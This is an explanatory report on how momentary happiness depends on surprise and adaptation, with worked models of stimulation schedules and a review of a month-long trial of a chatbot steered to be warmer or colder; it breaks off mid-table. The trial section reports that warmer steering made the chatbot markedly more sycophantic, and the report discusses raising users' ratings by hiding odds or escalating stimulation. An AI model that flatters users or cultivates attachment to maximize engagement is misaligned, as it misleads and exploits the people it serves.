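*A computational and neural model of momentary subjective well-being* (Rutledge, Skandali and colleagues, 2014) tested how happiness depends on expectations by having people gamble for small sums. In a brain scanner, 26 people each made 150 choices between a certain amount and a gamble with two equally likely outcomes. Every two or three trials, they moved a slider to answer "How happy are you at this moment?" They started with £20 and finished with an average of £28.51, but their average happiness rating did not rise. It was 60 out of 100 at the start and 54 at the end, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

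Their ratings did change a lot along the way, typically by about 17 points from one to the next. This equation accounted for 47% of the variation in a person's ratings, on average:

Happiness(t) = w₀ + w₁ Σ γᵗ⁻ʲ CRⱼ + w₂ Σ γᵗ⁻ʲ EVⱼ + w₃ Σ γᵗ⁻ʲ RPEⱼ

Each Σ adds up the trials from the first (j = 1) to the current one (j = t).

- w₀ is the person's baseline happiness.
- CR, the certain reward, is the amount the person received on trials where she turned down the gamble.
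- EV, the expected value, is the average of the two possible outcomes of a gamble she accepted.
- RPE, the reward prediction error, is what the gamble paid minus its expected value. It is positive for a good surprise and negative for a bad one.
- γ, a number between 0 and 1, makes older trials count for less. It averaged 0.61, so £1 won five trials ago had only 8% of the effect of £1 won just now.

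The weights w₁, w₂ and w₃ set how strongly each kind of event affects happiness. *A Definition of Happiness for Reinforcement Learning Agents* (Daswani and Leike, 2015) reports them as 0.52, 0.35 and 0.8, on a scale where 1 is one standard deviation of a person's ratings. If we read these as effects per pound and start from a baseline of zero, three trials might go as follows.

| Trial | Effect of this trial | Left over from earlier trials | Happiness |
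|---|---|---|---|
| Gambles on £2 or nothing, gets £2 | 0.35 × 1 + 0.8 × 1 = 1.15 | 0 | 1.15 |
| Gambles on £2 or nothing, gets nothing | 0.35 × 1 − 0.8 × 1 = −0.45 | 0.61 × 1.15 = 0.70 | 0.25 |
| Takes a certain £1 | 0.52 × 1 = 0.52 | 0.61 × 0.25 = 0.15 | 0.67 |

If the second gamble had been between nothing and losing £2, getting nothing would have been a relief. The expected value would have been −1 and the surprise +1, for an effect of −0.35 + 0.8 = 0.45. In general, an extra pound won from a gamble adds 0.8, while an extra pound of expected value subtracts 0.8 − 0.35 = 0.45.

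### Surprise or just reward?

Rutledge and colleagues then put a shorter version of the game in a phone app, where 18,420 unpaid players gave more than 200,000 ratings. When they divided the players into 92 groups of 200, all three weights were positive in every group, and surprises counted for more than expected values in all but one. Again, players' points rose over the game but their happiness didn't.

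The app results are weaker evidence for the role of surprise than their size suggests. Daswani and Leike reanalyzed them and found that a model that added up recent rewards, without expectations, fit almost as well as the original equation. The typical trial had an expected value near zero, so the reward and the surprise were usually nearly equal.

Rutledge and colleagues separated them better in a smaller laboratory experiment. For about half the gambles, they showed the 21 players only the words "outcome added to total" instead of the result. Choosing a promising gamble made players happier even if they never learned how it turned out. When they did see the result, a given payout pleased them less if they had expected more.

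A preregistered replication by another team, *Testing a computational model of subjective well-being* (2021), mostly confirmed the 2014 results. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) found in *Dissociable roles of reward prediction error in the contrasting mood dynamics* that surprises affected mood more than expected values did in all four of their gambling samples, which included 116 patients with mood or anxiety disorders. People with more symptoms specific to depression reacted less to surprises, so the same schedule of surprises would affect some users much less than others.

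However, *Assessing the validity and reliability of computational phenotyping of mood* found that mood correlated only weakly with the average reward over the last three trials (0.08 in a lottery, 0.21 in a quiz and 0.24 in a reasoning task) and even more weakly with surprise (0.06, 0.14 and 0.16, respectively). So surprise affects momentary happiness, but it doesn't seem to be the only influence, and outside gambling it may not be the main one.

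### From surprise to escalation

In the 2014 equation, pleasure can last without ever larger rewards. The happiness of someone who takes a guaranteed £1 on every trial would level off at 0.52 ÷ (1 − 0.61) = 1.33 above baseline and stay there. The players' happiness didn't grow with their total winnings, but that is compatible with a steady income remaining pleasant.

The argument for escalation needs two more premises. The first is that people learn to expect whatever they regularly get, which Rutledge and colleagues suggest might happen when rewards change permanently. The second is that a reward doesn't make people happier once they fully expect it. Daswani and Leike build this into their definition of happiness as the difference between how well things go, including any news about the future, and how well the person or program expected them to go. They prove that anyone who knows the odds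 perfectly has an expected happiness of zero, because only luck can then make them happy, and good and bad luck cancel out on average.

Expected rewards can still give pleasure under this definition. Daswani and Leike use "pleasure" for the reward itself and "happiness" for the surprise, so on their view a man could enjoy his usual breakfast every morning without it making him happy. The experiments have to determine whether the woman's slider measures the enjoyment or the surprise.

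Suppose it measures only the surprise. Each week's evenings become normal by the next week, so the company must add one unit of stimulation every Monday to stay one unit ahead. By the 52nd week, the evenings would be 51 units stronger than in the first. If the woman noticed the pattern, she would come to expect the extra unit, and the increases would have to grow.

A system that maximized her ratings could also keep them high by hiding how good the odds are. *The temporal representation of experience in subjective mood* (Keren, Zheng and colleagues, 2021) describes a similar system for studying mood. A program was designed to push players to the top of the happiness scale in the first and third of the game's three blocks, and to the bottom in the second. After each rating, it made the next surprises larger the further the player was from the target. It also kept a running total of past shortfalls,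 so the surprises grew if the player's mood didn't move.

The program changed people's moods more than a fixed series of surprises did. In the happy blocks, it let players win 70% of their gambles, so those who assumed the odds were even kept doing better than they expected. Afterwards, 65 of the 72 players who answered questions about it hadn't noticed. But the online version lasted only 15 minutes, and over a month of evenings many players would probably work out that they usually won.

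Lowering expectations is easier than raising rewards. Rutledge and colleagues imagine an airline that warns passengers of a 50% chance of a six-hour delay, then announces a delay of one hour. If we count each hour of delay as a loss of one pound and assume that the alternative was no delay, the warning has an expected value of −3. The announcement is then 2 hours better than expected, so the overall effect on happiness is 0.35 × (−3) + 0.8 × 2 = 0.55. Announcing a one-hour delay without the warning would have had an effect of −0.52. With the warning, the passengers would end up happier even though they left no earlier, but they would feel worse while they waited for the news, and they might stop believing the airline.

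Keeping people uncertain helps only if it stops them from learning how good things are. Once they know the odds, surprises average out to zero, so by the weights above, a gamble worth £1 on average adds 0.35, less than the 0.52 from a guaranteed £1.

### When bigger prizes don't help

The size of a reward may matter less than these calculations assume. In *Momentary subjective well-being depends on learning and not reward*, Blain and Rutledge (2020) had 75 people bet on races between two cars. Players saw how many points, from 10 to 80, they would earn if each car won, but had to learn from experience which car won more often. The points were unrelated to each car's chance of winning. In the stable version, the same car won 80% of the time. In the volatile version, the better car changed every 20 races.

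People took the prizes into account when choosing a car, but the size of a prize explained little of how happy they felt. Their happiness depended more on whether they had won and how likely they had thought a win was. Blain and Rutledge conclude that happiness depends on what people need to learn. Knowing the odds would help players choose in later races, but they couldn't use the size of one prize to predict the next. Blain and Rutledge expect prize size to matter in a game where players have to learn it.

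If they are right, the company could keep raising the prizes in its phone games without making the woman any happier. Giving her something new to learn might work better, but once she mastered one game she would need another, so she could come to need novelty instead of bigger prizes.

A simpler explanation is that people like winning. A model that counted only recent wins and losses, ignoring the odds, fit about as well in the volatile version and only slightly worse in the stable one. If that model is right, a player who wins at the same rate every week should stay equally happy without bigger prizes or new games.

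The results are also evidence against keeping people uncertain. Average happiness was 55.0 in the stable version and 49.5 in the volatile one, perhaps partly because players made worse choices when the odds kept changing. The difference was larger among people with more symptoms of depression.

### Why it might be useful to be hard to please

If people do get used to good things, it may be because this helps them find better ones. Dubey, Griffiths and Dayan (2022) tested this in *The pursuit of happiness* with simulated agents, simple programs that learn by trial and error which actions pay off. What an agent learned from was not always the actual reward r but a mixture:

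f = w₁r + w₂(r − Q) + w₃(r − ρ)

Here Q is the agent's current estimate of what the action is worth, and ρ is an aspiration level set by the designer. The second term makes a reward count for less as the agent gets used to it, and the third compares the reward with the aspiration level. Dubey and colleagues tried many combinations of weights and aspiration levels, and kept those whose agents collected the most actual reward.

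In some simulations, the agent searched a seven-by-seven grid for food. In others, it chose repeatedly among ten slot machines.

| Task | Reward collected by agents that learned only from r | Reward collected by agents with expectations or aspirations |
|---|---|---|
| Food stays in one place | 1,322 | 2,097 (aspiration only) |
| Food moves to another corner from time to time | 840 | 2,846 (expectation and aspiration) |
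| Slot machines whose payouts keep drifting | 32,220 | 34,609 (aspiration that keeps rising) |
| Slot machines that pay almost the same | 4,792 | 4,791 (aspiration that rises once) |

An agent with high aspirations is disappointed by every empty square, so it tries squares it hasn't visited. It also leaves sooner when the food moves. An agent that learns only from r comes to value the food's location so highly that it keeps waiting there long after the food has gone.

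Dubey and colleagues treat f as the agent's momentary happiness. The agent whose aspiration kept rising earned the most from the drifting machines, but its happiness fell steadily. When the machines paid almost the same, aspirations made agents less happy without increasing their earnings.

Happiness falls largely by definition, since f subtracts an aspiration that the designer keeps raising. The simulations therefore suggest why evolution might have made people hard to satisfy, but can't show that it did. Rising aspirations also weren't always best. In a larger grid where food was scarce, lowering the aspiration by 10% halfway through raised the average reward from 132 to 145.

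A designer who wanted high values of f instead of food could lower the aspiration. With an aspiration of −0.1, the agent gets a happiness of 0.1 from every empty square and will probably never find the food.

### From minutes to months

The gambling experiments are a poor guide to how pleasure changes over months. In the 2014 study, anything that happened more than ten trials earlier had almost no effect on happiness. The equation describes how people react to a series of small, similar prizes, but Wang and colleagues point out that moods can last for days or weeks.

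Models that fit a short game about equally well can also make opposite predictions about mood over a month. Keren and colleagues predicted mood better by assuming that players expect the average of everything they have received so far, which gives early outcomes a lasting influence. In their model, both good expectations and good surprises raise mood, so a player who gets the same good outcome every time stays above baseline even after it stops being surprising. Under Daswani and Leike's account, the same player would return to zero.

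Longer studies don't answer the question either. People seem to adapt much more fully to marriage than to unemployment, but those studies mostly measured life satisfaction, and none kept a source of pleasure constant to see whether the pleasure faded.

The company could run a better test by randomly assigning new subscribers to three groups for six months. One group would stay at the strength of the first week, one would get stronger material every Monday, and one would get no course. A fourth group could get varied programs at constant strength, in case people tire of repetition rather than of mild stimulation. Everyone would rate their feelings at random times during the evening, and those taking a course would also predict before each session how much they would enjoy it.

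If subscribers at constant strength learned to predict their enjoyment accurately and still felt better than people without the course, their pleasure would have lasted without escalation or surprise. If their ratings fell to the level of people without the course as their predictions became accurate, the case for escalation would be much stronger. The company would also have to check that subscribers hadn't just started giving the same pleasure a lower rating on the slider. It could occasionally ask them to choose between a session and a few extra minutes of something else they enjoy, and see whether the number of minutes needed to make them give up the session had changed.

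## How rising, steady and late stimulation score: a worked model

Until someone runs that trial, a model can at least show what would follow if subscribers adapted fully. *The Design of Experiential Services with Acclimation and Memory Decay* (Das Gupta, Karmarkar and Roels, 2016) presents a suitable model for companies that sell experiences, such as concerts or spa treatments. In the model, customers get used to what they are given, and early moments fade from memory before late ones. The paper uses the model to find which order of activities would leave customers most satisfied afterwards. The same equations give total experienced pleasure, so we can score one schedule in several ways and see where the scores differ.

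### A reference level that follows the stimulation

Li, Dai and Qi (2021), in *A Theory of Interior Peaks*, restate the model compactly. Let u be the strength of the stimulation at some moment and b the person's reference level. Momentary pleasure is the gap between them:

v = u − b

The reference level moves toward the stimulation, and moves faster when the gap is wide:

db/dt = a(u − b)

Here a is the speed of adaptation. If stimulation falls below what the person has come to expect, v is negative and she feels worse than neutral until her reference level comes down.

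The remembered score adds up the same pleasure but gives each moment less weight the longer before the end it came:

S = ∫ v(t) e^(−ω(T − t)) dt

where T is the time at which the episode ends and ω is the speed at which memory fades.

Total experienced pleasure is the plain sum of v, and it has a surprisingly simple form. Since u − b is just v, the reference level rises at a times the person's pleasure at every moment. Adding this up over the whole episode gives

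total experienced pleasure = (b at the end − b at the start) ÷ a

The total depends only on how far the reference level rose. Two schedules that leave a person equally accustomed to stimulation therefore give her the same total pleasure, even if the moment-to-moment pleasure differs.

### Five schedules, three scores

The following example is invented for this report. An episode has four periods, which could be evenings or weeks. The reference level starts at 0 and moves halfway toward the stimulation in each period (a = 0.5). Stimulation can range from 0, an ordinary evening, to 8, above which it would stop being pleasant. In memory, each period counts half as much as the one after it.

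The table shows two schedules, one that supplies the maximum stimulation throughout and one that rises from 2 to 8. Each cell gives the stimulation minus the reference level.

| Period | Weight in memory | Pleasure, steady maximum | Pleasure, rising |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1/8 | 8 − 0 = 8 | 2 − 0 = 2 |
| 2 | 1/4 | 8 − 4 = 4 | 4 − 1 = 3 |
| 3 | 1/2 | 8 − 6 = 2 | 6 − 2.5 = 3.5 |
| 4 | 1 | 8 − 7 = 1 | 8 − 4.25 = 3.75 |

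The steady maximum gives 8 + 4 + 2 + 1 = 15 points of pleasure, and the rising schedule gives 2 + 3 + 3.5 + 3.75 = 12.25. The formula gives the same totals, because the reference level ends at 7.5 under the steady maximum and 6.125 under the rising schedule, and dividing these by 0.5 gives 15 and 12.25. With the memory weights, the steady maximum scores 1 + 1 + 1 + 1 = 4, and the rising schedule scores 0.25 + 0.75 + 1.75 + 3.75 = 6.5.

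Here are all five schedules, with a peak-end score that averages the highest and the last momentary pleasure.

| Schedule | Stimulation | Total pleasure | Fading-memory score | Peak-end score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steady maximum | 8, 8, 8, 8 | 15 | 4 | 4.5 |
| Rising | 2, 4, 6, 8 | 12.25 | 6.5 | 3.75 |
| Steady 5 | 5, 5, 5, 5 | 9.375 | 2.5 | 2.81 |
| Late burst | 0, 0, 0, 8 | 8 | 8 | 8 |
| Falling | 8, 6, 4, 2 | 6.5 | −1.5 | 2.75 |

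The late burst has the second-lowest total pleasure but the best score on both versions of memory. The person receives no stimulation for three periods, so they have not adapted to it when the full 8 arrives. The steady maximum gives almost twice as much total pleasure, but more than half of it comes in the first period, which has nearly faded from memory by the end.

The two memory scores rank rising and the steady maximum differently. The peak-end rule favors the steady maximum because its opening 8 counts as the peak no matter how long ago it was. Under fading memory, which favors rising, that opening adds only one point. Experiments have found support for the peak-end rule, but people also give some weight to the average, so a company can't use either score to predict exactly how its subscribers will rate a month.

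The rising, steady 5 and falling schedules all supply 20 units of stimulation, but the rising one gives nearly twice as much pleasure as the falling one. The order of the stimulation changes the pleasures themselves, as it did for the man who drank his beer before the football game, so this result doesn't contradict the theory of Kahneman and colleagues.

Written in terms of stimulation, the total for four periods is

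u₄ + u₃/2 + u₂/4 + u₁/8

because early stimulation raises the reference level and makes everything after it less enjoyable. The fading-memory score is

u₄ − u₂/4 − u₁/4

so a pleasant opening actually lowers it. One extra unit in the first period adds 1/8 to the score directly. It then reduces pleasure by 1/2 in the second period, 1/4 in the third and 1/8 in the fourth. After weighting, each of those losses costs 1/8, which leaves the score 1/4 lower.

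The late burst's lead over the steady maximum depends on fast adaptation. If the reference level moved only a quarter of the way each period, the steady maximum would have a fading-memory score of 8.1, just ahead of the late burst's 8.

The pleasure from the late burst also depends on the burst being unexpected. *Temporal Profiles of Instant Utility During Anticipation, Event, and Recall* (Baucells and Bellezza, 2016) assumes that people adapt to an event while they are still looking forward to it. If the woman spent the three empty periods imagining the burst, and imagining it raised her reference level as fast as experiencing it would, she would start the fourth period with a reference level of 7 and get 1 point of pleasure from the burst instead of 8. She would have had some pleasure from the anticipation, but a company that scored only the session would not count it.

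Baucells and Bellezza have some evidence that people adapt to events they are looking forward to. They asked 373 people who had signed up for an obstacle race how excited they were that day. Among those in the first third of the wait, 88% gave at least 6 out of 7, compared with 70% in the middle third and 81% in the last. Each stage had different respondents, so the survey didn't track how any one person's excitement changed. People who had run such races before were also slightly more excited than newcomers, although in the model, repetition dulls excitement. Baucells and Bellezza suggest that people who disliked their first race may not have signed up again. The survey therefore doesn't show whether a second month with the same kind of finale would please the company's subscribers less.

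### How long escalation can last

Suppose the company wants to keep momentary pleasure at 4. In the first period it supplies 4. That raises the reference level to 2, so in the second period it must supply 6. The amount needed keeps rising by 2 each period, to 8 in the third and 10 in the fourth. The maximum is 8, so from the fourth period on the most the company can do is supply 8, and pleasure falls to 2, then 1, then 0.5.

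To hold pleasure at a constant level, stimulation must rise each period by *a* times that level. The woman's ratings stayed 1 point above neutral for four weeks. If the model described her and half of the gap closed each week, the company's Monday increases would have had to average half a unit to keep her there.

Slower adaptation gives the company more time. With a = 0.1, stimulation has to rise by only 0.4 per period to hold pleasure at 4, so the schedule first exceeds the maximum in the twelfth period instead of the fourth. But at any speed of adaptation, the reference level can't rise above 8 if stimulation never does, so total pleasure can't exceed 8 ÷ a, which is 16 points when a = 0.5. The steady maximum produces 15 of those points in four periods, and continuing it for ten years would add only one more.

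An escalating schedule therefore spreads out a limited supply of pleasure. A course of 4, 6, 8 and 8 gives 4, 4, 4 and 2 points, a total of 14. That is one point less than the steady maximum, but someone who prefers four good evenings to one wonderful evening and three ordinary ones might accept the loss.

### Paying it back

When the course ends, stimulation drops to 0 immediately, but the reference level doesn't. After the steady maximum it is 7.5, so the first ordinary evening scores −7.5. The next scores −3.75, then −1.875, and so on. These scores add up to −15, which cancels the 15 points of pleasure the course gave.

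Total pleasure is zero under every schedule once the reference level returns to where it started, because total pleasure equals the rise in the reference level divided by a. The rising schedule gains 12.25 points during the course and loses 12.25 afterward, and the late burst gains 8 and loses 8. In this example, half of the loss comes in the first period after the course and 94% within four periods.

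Reducing the stimulation gradually would make each bad evening milder, but there would be more of them. The falling schedule scores much worse than the rising one because part of its withdrawal happens during the measured course, where its last two periods feel like −1 and −2.5. All of the rising schedule's withdrawal comes after measurement ends. If the company kept measuring until its subscribers were back to normal, all five schedules would have the same total.

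The company's slider would record the pleasure but miss the repayment.

A result this exact depends on strong assumptions, and the least certain is that people adapt completely. Suppose instead that only half of the reference level counts against pleasure, so that v = u − b/2. The steady maximum then gives 8, 6, 5 and 4.5 points, for a total of 23.5, and the following evenings subtract only 7.5. The person keeps 16 points, half of the 32 units of stimulation she received. Someone who adapts by 90% keeps a tenth. We can't determine from the gambling experiments which fraction is right for a month of entertainment, and that fraction determines whether the course does any lasting good.

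People might also feel the loss from dull evenings more strongly than an equal gain in pleasure. If losses counted double, the steady maximum would leave its subscriber 15 points worse off than if she had never signed up. For her loss to be six times her gain, as in the earlier example of the bored evenings, each point lost would have to count six times as much as a point gained, or the course would have to do some harm that the model leaves out.

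Memories could reduce the debt or even outweigh it. Minardi and Savochkin (2023), in *Time for Memorable Consumption*, model a person whose well-being at each date comes partly from current consumption and partly from remembering the past. An evening she spends fondly remembering the finale would then count as more than zero stimulation. Baucells and Bellezza expect this to matter most for big events. In their model, nearly all the pleasure of an ice cream comes from eating it, whereas most of the pleasure of a honeymoon comes from remembering it. However, they hold the reference level fixed after the event to keep the mathematics manageable, and admit that letting it decay would be more realistic. Their model therefore doesn't show whether the memories of a honeymoon make up for a dull return to work.

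### What life evaluation would add

The model has no equation for life evaluation. To include it, suppose that when the course ends the woman judges her ordinary life, with a stimulation of 0, against her raised reference level. Her life evaluation then changes by −b:

- falling: −3.25
- late burst: −4
- steady 5: −4.69
- rising: −6.125
- steady maximum: −7.5

Under these assumptions, this ranking must be the exact reverse of the ranking by total pleasure, because total pleasure is proportional to the final reference level and life evaluation falls by that level. Her life evaluation would be highest with no stimulation at all.

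The evidence on life satisfaction does not establish this assumption, and there is good reason to doubt it. Tversky and Griffin, in *Endowment and Contrast Effects in Judgements of Well-being*, distinguish two opposite effects of a happy memory. Endowment adds to well-being directly, while contrast raises the standard for judging later events. The assumption includes only contrast. Suppose that each point of pleasure from the course also added a fixed amount to the woman's view of her life. With a = 0.5, a course that raises her reference level by 1 has given her 2 points of pleasure. If each point added more than 0.5, endowment would outweigh contrast, and the ranking would match the ranking by total pleasure.

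Either effect would probably be tiny for half an hour of comedy a day. The assumption is more plausible for someone who spends most of her free time on the source of stimulation and has little else to compare it with.

### The best order for a fixed program

A company often has to decide the order of activities it has already chosen, as a band does with its songs. Das Gupta and colleagues found that a short experience should rise steadily to its best activity, while a long one should follow a U-shape, starting fairly high, dipping, and then rising to a strong finish.

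Roels (2019) reviews this research in *Optimal Structure of Experiential Services* and explains which assumptions produce each shape. With fading memory alone, the best activities belong at the end because people remember the end best. With adaptation alone, a rising order is again best, since each activity then benefits from comparison with weaker ones. When both apply, they can conflict, because a steep rise at the end requires weak activities just before it. The stronger activities that don't fit at the end are safest at the beginning, because by the end people have mostly forgotten the disappointment of moving from them to weaker ones.

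In the invented example, the choice between a rising and a U-shaped order may matter little. With the same speeds of adaptation and forgetting and five activities of strengths 1 to 5, the order 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 has a fading-memory score of 3.56, and the U-shaped order 3, 2, 1, 4, 5 scores 3.69. With only four periods, a U-shape does not raise the score. Roels likewise reports that these designs are fairly robust, so a company that is slightly wrong about its customers would usually lose little.

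Choosing the activities matters more than ordering them. Li and colleagues found that a long program may score best if it includes the worst activities available and skips the middling ones, because the worst provide contrast. Suppose the company must fill four periods from eight activities with strengths from 1 to 8. If it plays the best four in the order 5, 6, 7, 8, the fading-memory score is 5.25 and the total pleasure is 13.6. Replacing the 5 and 6 with the 1 and 2 makes the first half worse, which lowers the total to 12.1 but raises the score to 7.25, so subscribers would remember the course as better.

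This may explain why some advisers see little conflict between enjoyment and memory. The Darden School of Business, drawing on a teaching case co-written by Baucells, advises bands to play well-loved songs first and last and less popular ones in between. It says this order suits both enjoyment during the concert and the memory of it, and that the two scores are highly correlated. In the invented example, total pleasure and the fading-memory score are also highly correlated as long as the activities are fixed. Across all 24 orders of stimulation levels 2, 4, 6 and 8, the correlation is 0.97, and the rising order is best for both. The scores diverge when the company can also change what it supplies, as with the late burst.

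The case for a softer middle is stronger if people also become satiated. Satiation depends on how much someone has already had, so a steak is less enjoyable after a filling appetizer, even for a diner who never expected a better one. If satiation wears off gradually, as it can in Roels's model, a break or a weak stretch can make the following activities more enjoyable, and the best program may have several dips. If it never wears off, or disappears at once, the rising order is again best in the cases he analyzes. When the company can choose the strength of each activity within a fixed budget, and customers adapt and forget but don't become satiated, he finds that it should widen the gap between stimulation and reference level throughout, so that momentary pleasure rises.

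A program can also build toward its end without getting louder. Roels considers stories and games whose outcome is uncertain. If customers enjoy suspense and their memories fade, the best plan is to reveal the outcome only in the last period and let their beliefs about it swing more widely as the end approaches. If they enjoy surprise, revealing the outcome early can sometimes be better. If readers knew that every mystery named the murderer in its last chapter, they would ignore any earlier revelation.

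He considers the peak-end rule "deceptive for design", because it would give the same score to every order with the same ending. That holds only if the order doesn't affect how pleasant each activity feels. In the invented example, changing the order from 2, 4, 6, 8 to 6, 4, 2, 8 keeps the same ending but raises the peak-end score from 3.75 to 5.6, because the opening is stronger and the ending now follows a dull period. The fading-memory score falls from 6.5 to 5.5. A company would need to know which rule its customers follow to choose between these two orders.

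### When the best part belongs earlier

Real performances often have their high point in the middle. At the 1993 Super Bowl, Michael Jackson played "Billie Jean" second of five songs. In the original model this can't be the best order, because all activities fade from memory at the same speed. Li and colleagues changed that assumption so that people remember the best activity for longer than the others.

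To see why this helps, suppose three activities have strengths of 1, 7 and 8, and memory keeps 80% of the best one each period but only 50% of the others.

- In the order 1, 7, 8, the score is 0.25 + 3.25 + 4.25 = 7.75.
- In the order 1, 8, 7, it is 0.25 + 6 + 2.75 = 9.
- In the order 8, 1, 7, it is 5.12 − 1.5 + 4.5 = 8.12.

The 8 is memorable enough that it doesn't need to come last, and it feels best right after the 1. It should come last if less than about 63% of its memory remained after each period, and first if more than about 94% did. Li and colleagues also found that a peak in the middle works best when the second-best activity is nearly as good as the best. In their simulations with strengths of 0.1, 2.9 and 3, the middle was the best place for the peak in at least 88% of cases, depending on the conditions. When the two weaker activities both had a strength of 1.5, this fell to at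 most about 5%.

All of these models assume that a good experience makes the next one less enjoyable. *The Engineering of Consumer Experiences Under Affect Assimilation and Quality Contrast*, by Deshmane, Martínez-de-Albéniz and Roels, adds an opposite effect called affect assimilation. High quality still raises the standard for later activities, but enjoying one activity also makes people enjoy the next one more. Suppose that half of the pleasure from one activity carries over to the next, and that nobody adapts. Activities worth 8 and then 4 give 8 + (4 + 4) = 16, while 4 and then 8 give 4 + (8 + 2) = 14, so the better activity should now come first.

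When both mood and standards matter, the best order of activities depends on which changes faster. Deshmane and colleagues show that, if early and late activities count equally, the best program never dips in the middle when enjoyment carries over into mood faster than standards adjust, and never peaks in the middle when standards adjust faster.

They fitted the model to online ratings of films, books, tourist attractions and restaurants, and found both influences in all four. *Intertemporal Spillovers in Consumer Experiences*, an earlier version of the work, reports that the influences were stronger between similar activities and between activities close together in time. Nightly sessions of comedy and games are similar activities and occur close together.

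The evidence for contrast is less direct than the evidence for assimilation. For books, attractions and restaurants, the higher quality of past activities on its own predicted better ratings later. It predicted worse ratings only after the researchers controlled for how much the person had enjoyed those activities. That may be the right way to separate two influences that usually occur together, but people also chose what to read and where to eat. The researchers tried to correct for those choices statistically, whereas a company could assign the order of its evenings at random.

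Roels called for laboratory and field tests to estimate how fast people adapt, become satiated and forget, and to check whether they prefer the recommended orders. A useful first test for the entertainment course would give some subscribers the strongest week first and others the strongest week last. Both groups would rate the sessions and the month, then rate their ordinary evenings for several weeks afterwards. If the model is right, the second group should enjoy the course more and remember it more fondly, but have duller evenings after it ends.

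## What a month with a friendly chatbot did to liking, attachment and well-being

Nobody seems to have run that test on an entertainment course, but a chatbot trial comes fairly close. In *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (Kirk, Davidson and colleagues, 2025), British adults talked to a chatbot for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks. They reported how engaging each conversation was, how their mood had changed, how sad they were when the week's conversations ended, and how their mental health was before and after the month. Each chatbot stayed equally friendly throughout, so the trial shows what happened to people's enjoyment when its source stayed the same.

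Of the 2,028 people who signed up, 1,996 had at least one conversation and 1,820 reached the last session. About a third had already used AI for company or emotional support in the past year, mostly through general-purpose chatbots such as ChatGPT.

### Five strengths of friendliness

Kirk and colleagues used Llama-3.1-70B, an open language model. Language models turn text into long lists of numbers before they reply. From thousands of pairs of warm and cold replies, the researchers worked out a list of numbers, called a steering vector, to add at one stage of this process. Adding it made the replies warmer, subtracting it made them colder, and adding it at half strength had a weaker effect.

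The researchers used five steering strengths, from −1 to 1 in steps of 0.5. At 1, the chatbot joked, expressed emotions, claimed to have had experiences of its own and showed a personal interest in the user. At −1 it was formal and impersonal, and at 0 it behaved as it normally would. Written instructions could have produced similar personalities, but users can override those instructions through conversation. When simulated users asked for a different manner halfway through, chatbots with written instructions shifted by about 4 points on a 10-point scale of friendliness, while steered chatbots shifted by less than 0.25.

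The friendlier settings also made the model more sycophantic. On a standard test, 37% of its answers were sycophantic at a strength of −1.5 and 89% at 1.5, though both strengths were slightly outside the range used in the trial. People in the trial may therefore have been responding partly to flattery.

A computer randomly assigned each person to one strength for the whole month. It also assigned half of them to talk about personal matters, such as health and relationships, and the other half to debate British policy. Another 1,506 people had only one session with a chatbot and answered further questions roughly a month later.

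### Enjoyment faded, but not only for the friendly versions

The table compares the two friendly versions (0.5 and 1) with the two cold ones (−0.5 and −1). Scores are out of 100.

| Rating | Average lead of the friendly versions | Change during the month |
|---|---|---|
| How engaging the chatbot was | 7.4 | Lead shrank from 11 to 4 |
| How helpful the chatbot was | 0.2 (no clear difference) | Little change |
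| Mood after talking | 2.5 | Lift from the friendly versions shrank |
| Feeling understood by the chatbot | 10.3 | Lead shrank |
| Sadness that the week's conversations were over | 6.0 | Lead grew |
| Likelihood of seeking AI companionship in future | 5.8 | One rating before the month and one after |

People rated how engaging the chatbot was just after each conversation, so the ratings are remembered scores, though for episodes of only a few minutes. Ratings of the friendly versions fell by 0.17 points per session, while ratings of the cold ones rose by 0.19. From the first session to the twentieth, the friendly versions lost about 3 points and the cold ones gained nearly 4. Slightly more than half of the narrowing in the friendly versions' lead came from people finding the cold ones more engaging over time.

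The adaptation model predicts both changes, because people get used to a warm chatbot or a cold one. But people may also have learned to appreciate a chatbot that kept to the point. Kirk and colleagues fitted straight lines to the ratings, so we can't tell whether the remaining 4-point lead would have vanished in a second month or stayed, as it would if people adapt only partly.

The trial's closest measure of momentary pleasure is mood, which people rated immediately before and after conversations about personal matters, but not after policy debates. The improvement in mood from the friendly versions shrank by 0.12 points per session, or more than 2 points by the end of the month, while the effect of the cold versions hardly changed.

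The lift was small, and the twenty ten-minute conversations took up a little over three hours of the month. If the extra 2.5 points lasted only during the conversations, they would add about 8 point-hours to the month's total. A drop of 0.02 points over the rest of the month's waking hours would cancel that gain. The ratings taken just before each conversation might have shown such a drop, but Kirk and colleagues used them only as a baseline for the ratings afterward.

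Nobody rated the month's conversations as a whole, the way the woman rated her course. The closest measure is that 93% of participants agreed they had enjoyed the study. That figure combines the warm and cold versions, and people may have been thinking of the pay.

### A moderate dose worked best

At a strength of 0.5, people found the chatbot most engaging, became most attached to it and were most likely to want AI companionship later. All of these scores were lower at full strength. The replies still made sense, so Kirk and colleagues suspect that people were put off by a machine that showed too much emotion or claimed to have lived a human life.

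If a company tried to prevent boredom by starting the chatbot at 0.5 and making it friendlier every Monday, it would be moving toward a setting that people liked less. However, the people who had the chatbot at full strength had it from the first day, and the trial can't rule out that they would have liked it better if they had reached that setting gradually.

### Sadness at parting

Every Friday, people rated how much they agreed with the statement "I feel sad that my conversations with the AI are finished this week". Agreement rose by about 2 points a week on average, and faster with friendlier chatbots, but people felt less understood by the chatbot as the weeks passed. Kirk and colleagues see this as a split between liking and wanting.

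Most of the rise in sadness came in the last week, which makes it weaker evidence of wanting than a steady rise would be. "Finished this week" meant a break until Monday on the first three Fridays, but a permanent end on the fourth. People can be sad that something is ending without having come to want it more.

Participants' plans for the future are better evidence. After a month with a friendly version of the chatbot, people rated themselves 5.8 points more likely to seek AI companionship than people who had used a cold version, adjusting for their initial ratings. Among those who had only one session, the difference a month later was 1.3 points, which could be due to chance. So repeated conversations with a friendly chatbot seem to have created some demand for more.

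At the end of the study, Kirk and colleagues also told participants that the servers would shut down and let them either say goodbye to the chatbot, which took extra time, or leave at once for the same pay. 44% stayed to say goodbye, and the odds of doing so were twice as high after a month as after a single session. But the friendly versions did not get significantly more goodbyes than the cold ones overall, because many people also said goodbye to the coldest version. Of those who did, 16% felt more negative about the chatbot afterwards, compared with 2% to 3.5% for the other versions.

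### Liking it less and wanting it more

Averages can hide opposite reactions among participants, so Kirk and colleagues estimated separate trends for each person. They combined likeability and engagingness into one measure of liking and used sadness at parting as the measure of wanting.

| | Wanting rose | Wanting fell |
|---|---|---|
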